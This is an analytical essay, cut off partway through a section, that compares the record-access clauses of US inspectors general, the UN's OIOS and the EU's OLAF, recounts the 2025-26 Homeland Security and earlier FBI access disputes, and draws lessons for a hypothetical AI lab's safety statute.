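# Access clauses of inspectors general, the UN oversight office and OLAF, and what an AI lab's safety statute could copy

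## The three offices and what their access clauses say

Large public organisations usually have an internal oversight office that audits the accounts, inspects programmes and investigates misconduct. Its staff work inside the organisation but independently of management. However, the office can check only what it can see, and management holds the files. The legal texts that set up an oversight office therefore normally include an access clause, which gives the office a right of access to records and data, and in some cases to people and premises.

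Three access clauses have been in use long enough to learn from. They belong to the inspectors general of US federal agencies, the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) and the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF, from its French name). An international AI lab, if governments ever build one, would presumably have a safety authority, a body inside the lab that checks models and training runs independently of management. The lab's founding statute would likewise have to specify what that body may see.

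### Who created the offices and who controls their heads

Congress created the inspectors general through the Inspector General Act of 1978. More than 70 federal bodies had one by July 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Inspectors General*, and most inspectors general oversee a single agency. In the Cabinet departments and larger agencies, which the statute calls "establishments", the President appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent, and the President, not the agency head, can remove them. In smaller bodies the agency head appoints the inspector general and can fire them, which makes independent oversight awkward. Only the Postal Service's inspector general was protected from removal without cause.

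Even in the large departments, an inspector general works under the agency head's "general supervision". Twice a year the inspector general reports to the agency head, who has 30 days to pass the report to Congress. The head can add comments but cannot alter the text. For reports of "particularly serious or flagrant problems", the head has seven days.

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, created OIOS by resolution 48/218 B of 29 July 1994. OIOS replaced an Office for Inspections and Investigations that had lasted eleven months, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Office of Inspections and Investigations, 1993-1994* (1994). It oversees the resources and staff of the whole organisation, including organs with their own administration. In the year to June 2025 it issued 305 reports, not counting peace operations, on bodies from the Secretariat's departments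 to the refugee agency and the staff pension fund, according to OIOS's *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025).

The Secretary-General appoints the head of OIOS after consulting member states, and can remove the head only for cause. Both decisions need the Assembly's approval. The head serves one five-year term, a rule that member states repeated in the UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions* (2025). OIOS reports to the Secretary-General and to the Assembly. Until 2004 its reports reached the Assembly through the Secretary-General. Under the UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions 48/218 B and 54/244* (2005), OIOS now submits them directly, and the Secretary-General may comment in a separate document.

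The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up OLAF by a decision in 1999. OLAF's present powers come from *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013*, which the European Parliament and the Council of member states adopted in 2013 and amended in 2016 and 2020. OLAF investigates fraud against the EU budget wherever it happens, including in private companies. Inside the EU institutions, it also investigates serious professional misconduct. Its budget and posts are part of the Commission's, although the Commission is one of the institutions it investigates.

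The Commission draws up a list of candidates for OLAF's Director-General, Parliament and the Council agree on three of them, and the Commission appoints one for a single seven-year term. The regulation contains no removal procedure as such, but the Commission must consult a Supervisory Committee of five independent members before it disciplines the Director-General or waives the Director-General's immunity. A Director-General who thinks the Commission has threatened OLAF's independence can sue the Commission in the EU's Court of Justice. The Director-General reports at least once a year to Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the EU's Court of Auditors.

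On paper, then, the head of OIOS has the clearest protection of the three against dismissal. The access clauses are a separate matter.

### The operative words

The American clause is in section 406 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, where the Inspector General Act is now codified. Paragraph (a)(1) gives each inspector general "timely access to all records, reports, audits, reviews, documents, papers, recommendations, or other materials". The material must be "available to the applicable establishment" and relate to the programs and operations that the inspector general is responsible for. Paragraph (a)(6) adds "direct and prompt access to the head of the establishment" whenever the work requires it.

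Paragraph 4 of the UN Secretary-General's bulletin *Establishment of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (ST/SGB/273, 1994) gives OIOS staff the "right of access to all records, documents or other materials, assets and premises". It also gives them "direct and prompt access to all persons engaged in activities" under the UN's authority, who must cooperate fully with them.

Article 4(2) of the EU regulation gives OLAF a "right of immediate and unannounced access to any relevant information and data", on any type of medium, "relating to the matter under investigation". The right also covers access to the institutions' premises.

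### The parts of an access clause

Disputes about access tend to concern a few words of a clause, so it helps to examine the clauses part by part. Each has to cover seven questions, and none of the three covers them all.

| Part of the clause | US inspectors general (5 U.S.C. 406) | OIOS (ST/SGB/273) | OLAF (Regulation 883/2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the office may see | All records and other materials; the agency head in person | All records and assets; all persons working under UN authority | Any relevant information and data; accounts; staff, by request for interview |
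| Who judges relevance | Records must relate to the agency's programs; silent on who decides | No relevance test for records; OIOS decides what explanations it needs | Information must relate to an investigation; silent on who decides |
| Speed and notice | "Timely"; silent on notice | "Prompt" for people; no prior clearance; silent on speed for records | "Immediate and unannounced" |
| Which laws it overrides | All, unless Congress expressly limits inspectors general | Silent | None; it leaves several named laws intact |
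| Places and units | The inspector general's own agency; silent on premises | Premises; the whole organisation | Premises; every EU institution, body, office and agency |
| Who may refuse | The Attorney General, for grand jury material | Nobody named | Nobody named, but each institution sets some of the terms |
| What follows a refusal | A report to the agency head | A demand for compliance; an entry in the annual report | Silent on refusals inside the institutions |

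Several of these entries need more than a table cell.

Paragraph 4 of the UN bulletin sets no relevance test for records, so a manager who withholds a file as irrelevant cannot cite it in support. The bulletin's phrase "as they consider necessary" grammatically applies to the "information and explanations" that OIOS may obtain from people. The American clause does have a broad relevance test, but Congress did not name who judges relevance. Elsewhere in section 406, Congress left it to the inspector general to judge which investigations are "necessary or desirable" and whether a refusal is unreasonable. It is easy to infer that the inspector general judges relevance too, but the text doesn't state this.

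OLAF's access is narrower because it is tied to a particular allegation or investigation. The Director-General may open an investigation only on "sufficient suspicion" of wrongdoing, and OLAF's staff must carry a written authorisation that states the investigation's subject and purpose. Before an investigation opens, OLAF may search an institution's databases only where this is "indispensable" for assessing an allegation, and it may request in writing the documents it needs for that assessment. Inspectors general and OIOS also do routine audits, and their clauses let them request records without any suspicion of wrongdoing. For a body whose job is to notice problems early, this is probably the most important difference between the three texts.

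OLAF's clause has the strongest wording on speed. It allows "unannounced" access, though Article 4(4) requires that the institution be told whenever OLAF's staff investigate on its premises or consult its documents. The American clause provides for "timely" access but sets no deadline in days. Congress could have set one, as it did in the same section for the Attorney General, who has 15 days to decide on an inspector general's request for grand jury material (evidence from secret criminal proceedings).

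The clauses differ most in how they treat other laws that restrict access. Under wording Congress added in 2016, an inspector general has access "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access. The section itself makes one exception, which lets the Attorney General refuse a request for grand jury material on any of five grounds, including interference with a prosecution and a serious threat to national security. The Attorney General must then explain the refusal to Congress. This exception does not apply to the Justice Department's inspector general, who can request grand jury material like any other record.

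The European Union regulation, by contrast, applies "without prejudice to" the protocol on the EU's privileges and immunities, the statute for members of the European Parliament, the staff regulations and two data protection laws. An official who objects to OLAF's access on one of those grounds therefore has at least an argument. The UN bulletin has no rule for conflicts, so it doesn't settle whether paragraph 4 or a confidentiality rule prevails.

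The UN and EU clauses mention premises, but the American one does not. This difference matters less because section 406 also obliges agency heads to give inspectors general office space at headquarters and in the field, so their staff are often already in the building. With the Attorney General's authorisation, they can also seek search warrants, which require probable cause that someone has broken the law. An inspector general can only request help from other federal agencies, which have to provide it only "insofar as is practicable" and where neither statute nor their own regulations prevent it.

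The offices also differ in their access to people. The OIOS clause itself requires everyone who works under the UN's authority to cooperate. An inspector general has a right to see the agency head and can take sworn statements from others. OLAF "may request" interviews, but the duty of staff to cooperate comes from a separate implementing decision, in which each EU institution sets the terms of OLAF's investigations within it. The regulation requires every institution to include this duty but lets it choose the wording.

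Section 406 gives agency heads no general right to refuse an inspector general, although other sections of the same statute allow the heads of certain departments to stop an inquiry. But the American clause is weak on enforcement. Inspectors general can issue court-enforceable subpoenas to private companies and individuals, but Congress barred them from using subpoenas to get documents from federal agencies. When an agency unreasonably withholds a record, the inspector general is left with a duty to report the refusal to the head of the agency "without delay". That works well enough when a subordinate is being obstructive, but it does little when the head of the agency made the decision to refuse.

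The head of OIOS has the authority to "demand compliance" from managers who refuse or delay. OIOS must also summarise in its annual report, which member states read, any instance in which someone refused it information or assistance. For the year to June 2025 OIOS reported no "inappropriate limitations of scope". Managers may have cooperated, but that single sentence covers more than a thousand complaints of misconduct and several dozen audits, and it wouldn't include delays that OIOS chose to accept.

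The EU regulation has a detailed procedure for companies that resist an inspection, under which the member state's authorities must step in, with law enforcement if appropriate. Article 4, which covers investigations inside the institutions, has no such procedure, perhaps because its drafters assumed that an EU institution would obey EU law. The Director-General can describe "the problems encountered" in the annual report, and the right to sue the Commission might cover refusals that amounted to an attack on OLAF's independence.

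### The legal rank of each text

The strength of an access clause also depends on who can change it. The American clause is in an act of Congress, so an agency head who wants to change it has to persuade Congress. The EU regulation is also legislation, "binding in its entirety", and no institution can amend it alone. However, each institution writes its own implementing decisions, and the regulation leaves some substantive questions to them, such as the conditions under which OLAF may inspect a private phone that an official uses for work.

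The UN clause has a lower rank because it is in ST/SGB/273, an instruction from the Secretary-General to UN staff. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then Secretary-General, issued it on 7 September 1994, less than six weeks after the Assembly's resolution. A note at the end lists the paragraphs that repeat the resolution: 2, 7 to 11, 13, 14, 16, 19, 23, 25 to 27 and 29. According to the note, the rest are "additional provisions approved by the Secretary-General". Paragraph 4, which contains the access right, is not on the list, so its wording is the Secretary-General's own. The Secretary-General also runs the administration that OIOS oversees.

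The drafting history is consistent with the note. The United Nations' *Programme budget implications of the draft resolution* (1994) reproduces the operative text that delegates had before them that July. The text covers the office's functions, its reports and the appointment and removal of its head, but it contains no right to records or premises. It mentions access only once, to give staff members confidential access to the office so that they can report misconduct. Delegates revised the draft before they adopted it ("independence" became "operational independence"), so it can't settle the question alone. The draft gave OIOS the functions set out in A/48/640, an earlier document that also came from the Secretary-General.

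The rule that nobody may prohibit OIOS from acting within its mandate (paragraph 3) and the duty to list refusals in the annual report (paragraph 28) have the same origin as paragraph 4 and are also missing from the list. The Assembly itself set the head's term, protected the head against removal, and gave OIOS the authority to "initiate, carry out and report on any action" it considers necessary. It left access to files to the Secretary-General.

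The UN General Assembly has reviewed OIOS's mandate six times, roughly every five years, but the reviews of 2000, 2004, 2020 and 2025 do not mention its access to records. In the first, *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolution 48/218 B* (2000), the Assembly's concern about investigations was the protection of staff, and it asked the Secretary-General for rules to prevent abuse. The 2004 review was about reporting and follow-up. *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions* (2020) reaffirmed OIOS's authority to initiate and carry out any action, and the 2025 review did little more than repeat the head's term. An explicit endorsement of the access right, if one exists, would have to be in the 2010 or 2014 review or in another of the resolutions that OIOS lists as guiding its work.

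The Assembly arguably endorsed access by implication when it reaffirmed OIOS's authority, because an office can't "carry out" an audit without seeing the records. This argument seems right, and it would probably defeat an attempt by a Secretary-General to abolish access altogether. It is much weaker against a narrower restriction, such as an exemption for legal advice or for one sensitive unit, because OIOS could still carry out most of its work.

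A Secretary-General could attempt such a restriction by issuing a new bulletin. The last paragraph of ST/SGB/273 replaced two earlier bulletins, each about a year old, and nothing in the text requires the Assembly's approval to change paragraph 4. In practice the clause has been stable. The 1994 bulletin is still on OIOS's list more than thirty years later, and OIOS's *How we work* describes the office's access to staff and documents as "unrestricted". A Secretary-General who reduced that access would also have to answer to the member states, who next review the mandate at the Assembly's eighty-fourth session, which opens in 2029.

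## What "all records" covers, and whether it includes direct access to systems

An American inspector general has a right to "all records" that are available to the agency and relate to its programs. Inspectors general tend to treat this wording as decisive. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2019), which oversees the Environmental Protection Agency, called the Inspector General Act "unambiguous" and wrote that it requires timely access "without qualification", which slightly overstates the right, given those two limits. Congress chose most of the wording in 1978, before agencies kept their records in large databases, and did not specify how an inspector general is to get the records. This leaves the question of whether a right to every record in a database includes a log-in to the database, or whether the agency can run the searches itself and send over the results. The US Department of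 Homeland Security (DHS) and its inspector general clashed over this in 2025 and 2026.

### Who judges relevance

The American relevance test excludes very little. A record can qualify even if the agency doesn't own it, as long as it is "available to" the agency, and almost everything in an agency's files relates to one of its programs. But Congress didn't say who decides what is relevant, so an agency's lawyers can accept that the inspector general may see everything relevant and still demand, request by request, an explanation of why each item is relevant. DHS eventually took roughly this position.

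The OIOS bulletin has no relevance test for records, so UN lawyers would have fewer grounds for withholding them. Lawyers at an EU institution would have more, because the EU regulation ties OLAF's access to the matter under investigation. The Director-General defines that matter when opening a case, but an institution could still argue that a particular file falls outside it. When OLAF investigates an outsider, such as a company with an EU contract, it may also consult data that the institutions hold, but only where necessary to establish whether there has been fraud or other illegal activity.

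These differences matter most for risk analysis, which audit offices use to decide what to audit next. Analysts search a whole body of data, such as every payment or every arrest in a year, for patterns that seem wrong. At that stage there is no case and usually no allegation. The American and UN clauses leave room for this. OLAF's mostly doesn't, because before a case opens, Article 6 lets OLAF search databases only to assess an allegation. Even then, the search must be necessary and proportionate. OLAF sets the time limit, but the institution that holds the database sets the conditions in its own implementing decision. An AI lab's safety authority with the same wording would have to wait for an allegation before it searched the lab's training logs.

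Article 8(3) may offer a way round this. It obliges EU institutions to send OLAF, on request, "any other information, documents or data considered pertinent" to the fight against fraud, and it doesn't mention a case or an allegation. OLAF could perhaps use it to get bulk data for risk analysis. But the article doesn't specify who decides what is pertinent, and its use of "transmit" suggests that the institution prepares the data and sends it.

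### Eleven refusals at Homeland Security

DHS includes the US border, immigration and airport security agencies, the Secret Service and the federal disaster agency. Most of the public evidence about the dispute comes from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Department of Homeland Security obstruction of OIG work* (2026), a letter that Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent to the leaders of three congressional committees on 2 March. Cuffari wrote that the department had "systematically obstructed" the office's work over several months, and attached a list of eleven unreasonable denials of access.

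The next day Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, confronted the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, at a hearing. According to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026), Tillis described ten instances in which the department's leaders had misled investigators or prohibited inquiries. Cuffari's own list has eleven entries, all of which concern access to a system or a secret programme.

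The table groups the entries by what happened. One of the databases in the letter appears only as an acronym, TECS. *Undoing Accountability*, a report by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, expands it as Treasury Enforcement Communications System.

| System or programme | Who refused | What the inspector general wanted it for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement Integrated Database | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Audits, inspections and risk analysis | ICE revoked a log-in on 19 November 2025 after about ten years |
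| Integrated Security Management System | The department | Two criminal investigations | The department revoked a standing log-in on 29 September 2025 |
| BorderStat | Customs and Border Protection | An audit | Direct access refused; request of 10 January 2025 |
| TECS, a border screening database | Customs and Border Protection | An audit | Access refused; request of 23 May 2025 |
| Secure Flight | Transportation Security Administration | An audit | Direct access refused, extracts supplied; request of 18 July 2025 |
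| Unified Immigration Portal | Customs and Border Protection | Risk assessments | Predefined extracts only; request of 11 August 2025 |
| Integrated Decision Support | ICE | An audit | Access refused; request of 24 September 2025 |
| Counterintelligence Information Management System | Office of Intelligence and Analysis | A criminal investigation | Access blocked; request of 3 April 2025 |
| The same system | Office of Intelligence and Analysis | An audit of counterintelligence investigations | Access blocked; request of 16 September 2025 |
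| A secret programme of another intelligence agency | Office of Intelligence and Analysis | A review of how the Secret Service handles threat intelligence | Clearance step withheld; request of 5 September 2025 |
| A secret programme of another intelligence agency | Office of Intelligence and Analysis | A criminal investigation | Clearance step withheld; request of 24 October 2025 |

The two revocations are the clearest change from past practice. Cuffari's staff had used ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database since about 2015, for individual audits and to choose future ones. ICE cut them off at the request of Customs and Border Protection, a sister agency. The list doesn't include a reason. Investigators also lost direct access to the Integrated Security Management System, which holds detailed information on employees and contractors eligible to see classified material. They had been able to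 look people up in it without asking anyone.

Seven entries on Cuffari's list concern systems that the office asked to use but the department did not let it use. The Transportation Security Administration did supply extracts from one of them, Secure Flight, and Customs and Border Protection was willing to provide predefined extracts from another, the Unified Immigration Portal, which has data on arrests, detentions and releases. The list doesn't mention extracts for the other five, but the department may have offered them.

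Cuffari called the case of the Counterintelligence Information Management System "particularly egregious". Early in 2025 another law enforcement agency asked the inspector general's office to join a criminal investigation with national security implications. The office asked for access to the database on 3 April. On 28 July the department committed to providing access once the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, had authorised it. Cuffari's office obtained that authorisation on 5 September. When his staff compiled the list the following February, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis was still blocking the investigators.

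The last two entries concern a formality, the briefing that admits someone to a "compartmented" intelligence programme. Even people with a high security clearance can't see the programme's material without it. The Office of Intelligence and Analysis typically briefs DHS personnel once the agency that owns the data has approved the request. In both cases that agency had approved, but Intelligence and Analysis would not give the briefing. One of these refusals delayed a review that Cuffari's office began after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024.

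Both revocations and both refusals to brief happened between September and November 2025, so something seems to have changed in the department that autumn. But at least one of the requests for direct access came before Noem led the department, because Cuffari asked for BorderStat ten days before Trump's second term began. The list doesn't give a date for the refusal of that request.

### Why auditors want more than an extract

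An extract is the output of a query that someone in the agency wrote and ran. An auditor can check the records in it, for instance against paper files, but not whether any are missing.

Suppose an auditor asks for every detention that lasted longer than 72 hours, and the agency's analyst calculates the length from the release date. Any detainees without a recorded release date drop out of the results, and they may well be the people the agency held longest. The omission is unintentional, and the extract looks complete. An auditor with a log-in to the system could count the blank dates in a minute or two.

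The complaint in several of the entries is that auditors could not verify data without direct access to the system that held it. Without direct access to BorderStat, Cuffari's office "cannot independently assess completeness or reliability of data". For Secure Flight, the auditors received extracts but could not validate the data in them.

Auditors have partial remedies. They can ask for the query's code, watch the analyst run it, or compare the number of rows with a total from another source. These methods are good at catching honest mistakes, but they work less well if management has something to hide, since management chooses the analyst and the database, and an independent total may not exist. A log-in doesn't guarantee completeness either, because an administrator sets what the user can see and staff may not have recorded every event. But it lets the auditor change the query when the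 first answer looks odd, without explaining why to the agency.

The second reason is that a predefined extract covers only the questions someone thought of in advance. Cuffari's office wanted access to the Unified Immigration Portal for "real-time analytics to identify emerging risks and trends", and it's hard to define an extract for a trend that hasn't emerged.

A case at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is also part of DHS, illustrates what such analysis could find. Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (2026) describes an audit of the response to Hurricane Milton in Florida in 2024. FEMA staff, on their supervisor's instructions, had skipped 11 homes that displayed signs supporting Trump. They recorded the signs as the reason. The auditors pointed out that someone could have found the problem earlier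 because the evidence was in FEMA's own records, but senior officials had no duty to review those records.

In March 2025 the auditors asked for records of staff's contacts with survivors, to find out whether political bias had affected other disaster responses too. FEMA delayed, and in September 2025 the contractor that supported the records system shut it down because Noem had not acted on FEMA's request to fund the contract before it lapsed. FEMA told the auditors that it would need a new contract to restore the data, and the auditors could not determine whether there had been bias in the other responses.

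FEMA isn't on Cuffari's list of eleven, and the published account doesn't suggest that anyone let the contract lapse to stop the audit. Noem required personal sign-off on any spending above $100,000, a rule that critics blamed for many kinds of delays. With a log-in, the auditors could have used the system for about six months before it stopped working, instead of spending that time waiting for FEMA.

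The third reason is secrecy, which matters mainly in investigations of people. If an investigator has to ask the department for one employee's security file, someone in the department learns whom the investigator is interested in. Cuffari gave this as the reason for standing access to the Integrated Security Management System. In the counterintelligence case, the department proposed conditions that would have required the office to reveal details of the investigation to people who had no need to know them and who might have been connected to the allegations or the suspects. Cuffari added that this would create more witnesses who knew what steps the investigators had taken, which would complicate any prosecution.

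That third argument holds even if the extract is accurate, because the request for it could tip off the suspect.

### The department's case

Before going to Congress, Cuffari wrote to Noem on 19 December 2025 to ask for help with the denials. James Percival, the department's general counsel, replied on 30 January 2026. According to Cuffari, Percival maintained that the department would not provide the records until the inspector general had further justified the requests under a framework of "six distinct variables", which Cuffari's letter doesn't list. Percival also objected to what he described as a demand for "continuous, unlimited, and real time access to all information systems", and raised the prospect of "fishing expeditions". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) quotes his warning that complaining to Congress would be "bad faith and bordering on material misrepresentation".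 Percival's assistant asked Cuffari to enclose Percival's letter with any complaint.

Noem made a simpler version of the argument before the House Judiciary Committee on 4 March. She denied blocking any of the work and said Cuffari could have access to anything in the department if he provided a "scoping memo", a document that sets out what a review will cover. She said every inspector general gives one to every agency. "He wants unfettered access to every single thing in the department," she added. QOSHE's *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he's been 'systematically obstructed'* (2026), a repost of a report in The Hill, also includes a narrower statement from the department, which confined the memo to requests for classified databases. The department argued that access to classified information requires a need to know and that other intelligence agencies own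 much of what is on its classified servers.

This has some merit. When an inspector general asks for documents, the agency can see what it is handing over. A log-in is more open-ended, because the user can look at anything the account permits, relevant or not, and usually nobody checks beforehand. The Act limits the right to records that relate to the agency's programs, and those words have no effect unless somebody can apply them. A list of six factors might have been a clumsy attempt to do that.

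Standing log-ins are also a security risk, although the department doesn't seem to have emphasized this. An audit by Cuffari's office, reported by the news site FedScoop, found that Customs and Border Protection had failed to remove access when people left or changed jobs and had trouble identifying which accounts were privileged. An attacker could have used these weaknesses to get into its network. Each outside auditor's account is another to track, and auditors tend to want broad permissions. This seems to me a reason to manage their accounts properly rather than refuse them, but a security officer might reasonably disagree.

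### Cuffari's reply

Cuffari answered that none of this comes from the Act. The department may limit his access on only two grounds. One is a law that expressly mentions inspectors general and restricts what they may see. The other is a written decision by the Secretary, for national security or similar reasons, which Cuffari would have to pass on to the President and Congress. Percival had cited no such law, and Cuffari had never received such a decision from any Secretary, although Noem had recently asked for a list of all his pending work so that she could consider using the power.

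The wording of the Act seems to support Cuffari. The test is whether the records relate to the department's programs, and data on border crossings, arrests and airline passengers plainly do. The clause does not require a justification that satisfies the general counsel. Letting the department decide whether a request meets its six variables would give it a power to refuse that Congress gave only to the Secretary, who must explain a refusal in writing.

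The scoping memo argument is weaker than it sounds. When Cuffari's office begins an audit, inspection or evaluation, it already notifies the department in writing of the subject, scope and objective. Six of the eleven entries concern audits or inspections, so for those the department should have had something very like the document Noem requested. Three others concern criminal investigations, where practice is different. Mark Greenblatt, inspector general of the Interior Department for five years, told The Hill that he had never given his department a scoping memo for an investigation and had never heard of a colleague doing so.

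The point about classified information is also limited. It could apply only to the four entries on the counterintelligence database and the two compartmented programmes, and in three of those Cuffari already had approval from the Director of National Intelligence or the agency that owned the data. The remaining entries mostly concern immigration, border and travel databases, one of which had been open to his staff for a decade.

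Cuffari's answer on "continuous" access is less complete. He wrote that his office had not requested continuous, real-time access to all of the department's systems, which is true going by his list. But the office did want standing access to some systems, and it wanted live data from the Unified Immigration Portal for general risk assessment, not tied to a particular audit. He also assured Congress that his staff would not "rummage through DHS records with no clear purpose". Risk analysis has a purpose, but it would look a lot like rummaging to a suspicious general counsel. The better answer is that the Act allows access for risk analysis, because the relevance test doesn't require an open inquiry.

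Most of the detail about the refusals comes from Cuffari's side, and he has a troubled record. In 2024 a panel of inspectors general and other federal officials substantiated allegations that he had abused his authority and engaged in substantial misconduct, mostly in connection with an outside investigation into former employees who had complained about him or questioned his qualifications. The panel recommended action "up to and including removal", but President Biden took none. This record is a reason for some caution about Cuffari's tone, but it matters less for the facts, because the department did not deny withholding access. It said "we cannot give him access" until he agreed on scope.

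### After Noem

Trump announced on 5 March 2026 that Senator Markwayne Mullin would replace Noem (Price, *Trump says he's replacing Homeland Security Secretary Noem*, Associated Press, 2026). At Mullin's confirmation hearing on 18 March, the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, asked for a Secretary who would "protect and cooperate with independent oversight" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Nomination of Hon. Markwayne Mullin*, 2026). Lawyers for government whistleblowers made the same request in Just Security's *How Secretary Mullin Can Reform DHS*. They put the inspector general's independence first on their list of reforms but doubted that Mullin would complete any of them.

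There are some signs of a better relationship. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Kristi Noem's Humiliation Sealed in Sweeping DHS Purge* reported that Mullin had encouraged staff to cooperate with the inspector general and had dropped the $100,000 sign-off rule. But it is not publicly clear whether Cuffari's staff have regained access to any of the databases. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline, which runs to late June 2026, lists no restored access, and Government Executive's report on the FEMA audit that August mentioned the eleven denials without saying that the department had reversed them.

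A partial government shutdown makes it harder to judge. By April the office had paused about 85% of its audits and reviews for lack of money, while its criminal investigators worked without pay. Many of the people who would have used the databases were therefore not working. Cuffari had also told Congress that there were further denials and delays beyond the eleven, and that he would raise them with the department once it had funding again. In June the office announced new reviews of deaths in immigration detention and of the use of force at detention facilities. ICE's own data would be useful for these reviews, but it isn't clear from the announcement how the auditors will get it.

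### What the wording settles

The Act is clear about what an inspector general may see, but much less clear about whether they may get it by accessing an agency's systems directly. There are reasonable arguments on both sides.

One argument for including log-ins is that Congress gave inspectors general "access" to all records, and in ordinary English someone who receives only what another person has picked out doesn't have access to all of them. A right to all records is also of little use if its holder can't tell whether they have all arrived. And DHS itself had provided log-ins for years, apparently without anyone thinking this went beyond the law.

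One argument against this reading is that a database is a system that holds records, and the clause mentions only the records "or other materials". A harder objection is that the same section gives inspectors general "direct and prompt access" to the head of the agency but only "timely access" to records. A lawyer for the department could argue that Congress would have written "direct" for records too if it had meant it. Someone could reply that a direct meeting with the Secretary is quite different from a direct connection to a server, and that the 1978 drafters were hardly thinking about the second. That is reasonable, but whoever says it is in effect conceding that the text doesn't deal with direct access to systems.

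Brian Miller, then inspector general of the General Services Administration, argued for access to "documents, individuals, and information systems" in an article from the period of the 2009 economic stimulus (Miller, in *Three Ideas to Improve Effective Inspector General Access*). His listing systems separately from documents shows that auditors had come to see access to systems as part of their work, but a department could also cite it as evidence that access to documents does not automatically include access to systems.

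Cuffari's letter doesn't resolve this. The one court decision it cites is about a different issue, whether a government body can assert a privilege against federal criminal investigators. So the eleven entries probably don't all have the same legal strength. It's difficult to see any reading of the Act that would let the department provide nothing until the office justified itself. Predefined extracts are a bit more defensible, but "all records" can hardly mean only the records management chose in advance. If the department had promptly handed over a full copy of a database, it would have had a decent argument for compliance, even without giving anyone a log-in. A copy would also have solved much of the completeness problem, but it would have gone out of date, and it wouldn't have helped with secrecy unless the department copied everything every time without asking why.

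The two compartmented programmes fit the clause least well. The Act covers material "available to" DHS, and this material belonged to other agencies. If DHS's own intelligence staff could see it, it was arguably available to the department. But Cuffari needed somebody to give a briefing, and a right to records doesn't obviously include a right to one. An office can have a legal right of access, the owner's consent and the necessary clearance, and still have to wait for an official to do a routine task.

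The UN bulletin also predates most modern databases and doesn't mention electronic data. Like the American Act, it uses "direct and prompt" for access to people but not for access to records. However, it also gives OIOS a right of access to "assets", and a computer system is an asset in the ordinary sense of the word. OIOS can therefore argue from the text that it has a right to access the system itself, which Cuffari could not. A manager could answer that the drafters meant vehicles and equipment.

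OLAF's clause is the most modern of the three on this point. It covers information and data "irrespective of the type of medium on which it is stored", so an EU official can't argue that a database entry is not a document. The right to "immediate and unannounced" access also supports direct access to systems, since asking a database manager to prepare an extract would give the institution notice. But OLAF has a right only to the relevant information in a database, and a general log-in would show its investigators a great deal of irrelevant data as well. An institution could therefore cite the relevance test as a reason to filter the data first. The institution's position is even stronger before a case opens, because Article 6 lets it set the conditions on which OLAF obtains the information.

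Wording that covers records in any medium would not have helped Cuffari much, because DHS's objections were about who had to justify a request and how much of a system an auditor could see at once. Nobody at DHS is on record as arguing that a database entry isn't a record. On the two points DHS did dispute, OLAF's wording is less generous to investigators than the American wording.

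## When a secrecy law conflicts with a right to all records

From 2010 to 2016, the Justice Department and its inspector general disagreed about whether a right to "all records" includes records that another law requires officials to keep secret. The department's lawyers cited three such laws. In the Homeland Security dispute of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, that department's general counsel cited no law that limited what the inspector general could see.

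The dispute is useful to anyone drafting an access clause because it produced two opposite decisions, and almost nothing but the wording of the law changed between them. In July 2015 an office of government lawyers weighed the three secrecy laws against the Inspector General Act and a budget provision, and decided that the secrecy laws prevailed. Nine months later the same office considered a new budget provision with more explicit wording and decided that the inspector general prevailed.

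### Grand jury evidence, wiretaps and credit records

A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears prosecutors' evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure forbids government lawyers to disclose that evidence, with listed exceptions, and a court can punish a knowing breach as contempt. Title III, part of a 1968 crime statute, lets investigators share wiretap contents (calls and messages intercepted under a court order) only for certain purposes. An official who breaks this rule risks discipline, a lawsuit and sometimes prosecution.

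Credit records are a smaller category. In terrorism and intelligence investigations, the FBI can use a national security letter to demand consumer information from credit agencies, often without the consumer's knowledge. Section 626 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts what the FBI may do with this information.

The penalties help explain the FBI's caution. An agent could be taken to court for wrongly giving the inspector general a grand jury transcript, but wrongly withholding it would lead, at worst, to a complaint to the head of the department.

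For about two decades this didn't cause trouble. Michael Horowitz, who became the Justice Department's inspector general in 2012, told Congress that his office had received protected material in at least ten major reviews before the objections began, sometimes directly from the FBI (Horowitz (2014), in *Obstructing Oversight*). When the office reviewed how the FBI had failed to catch the spy Robert Hanssen, it had broad access to investigative files, and nobody screened them first.

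That changed in 2010, when the FBI's general counsel issued a legal opinion. Horowitz said he was "at a loss" to explain the change, according to the hearing record *Inspectors General* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2015). Neither the law nor his office's work had changed. In one review, the FBI supplied credit information at first and then stopped.

The FBI's lawyers listed about ten more categories of information that they thought the inspector general might not be entitled to see. Horowitz (2015), in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, named several, including patients' medical information, lawyers' communications with clients and anything subject to a non-disclosure agreement. The last is the most worrying, because an agency can sign a non-disclosure agreement whenever it likes.

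In practice the FBI mostly screened the requested records for protected material before handing them to the inspector general, which delayed the unprotected documents too. In two investigations into retaliation against FBI whistleblowers, the attachments to more than a hundred e-mails were still missing over six months after the request (Horowitz, in *Responses to Questions for the Record*).

When the FBI found records that a secrecy law protected, the inspector general had to ask the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General for them. Either could order the release after finding that the review would help them manage the department, and they always did. Brian Fallon, a department spokesman, said in 2014 that officials first had to identify an exception in the secrecy laws that allowed the release, according to the Washington Examiner's *US inspectors general say gov't has blocked access*.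 Horowitz was grateful for the permissions but objected to having to ask. A later Attorney General might refuse, and an inspector general who needs permission from the department's leaders to read its files is not very independent of them.

### What the secrecy laws already allowed

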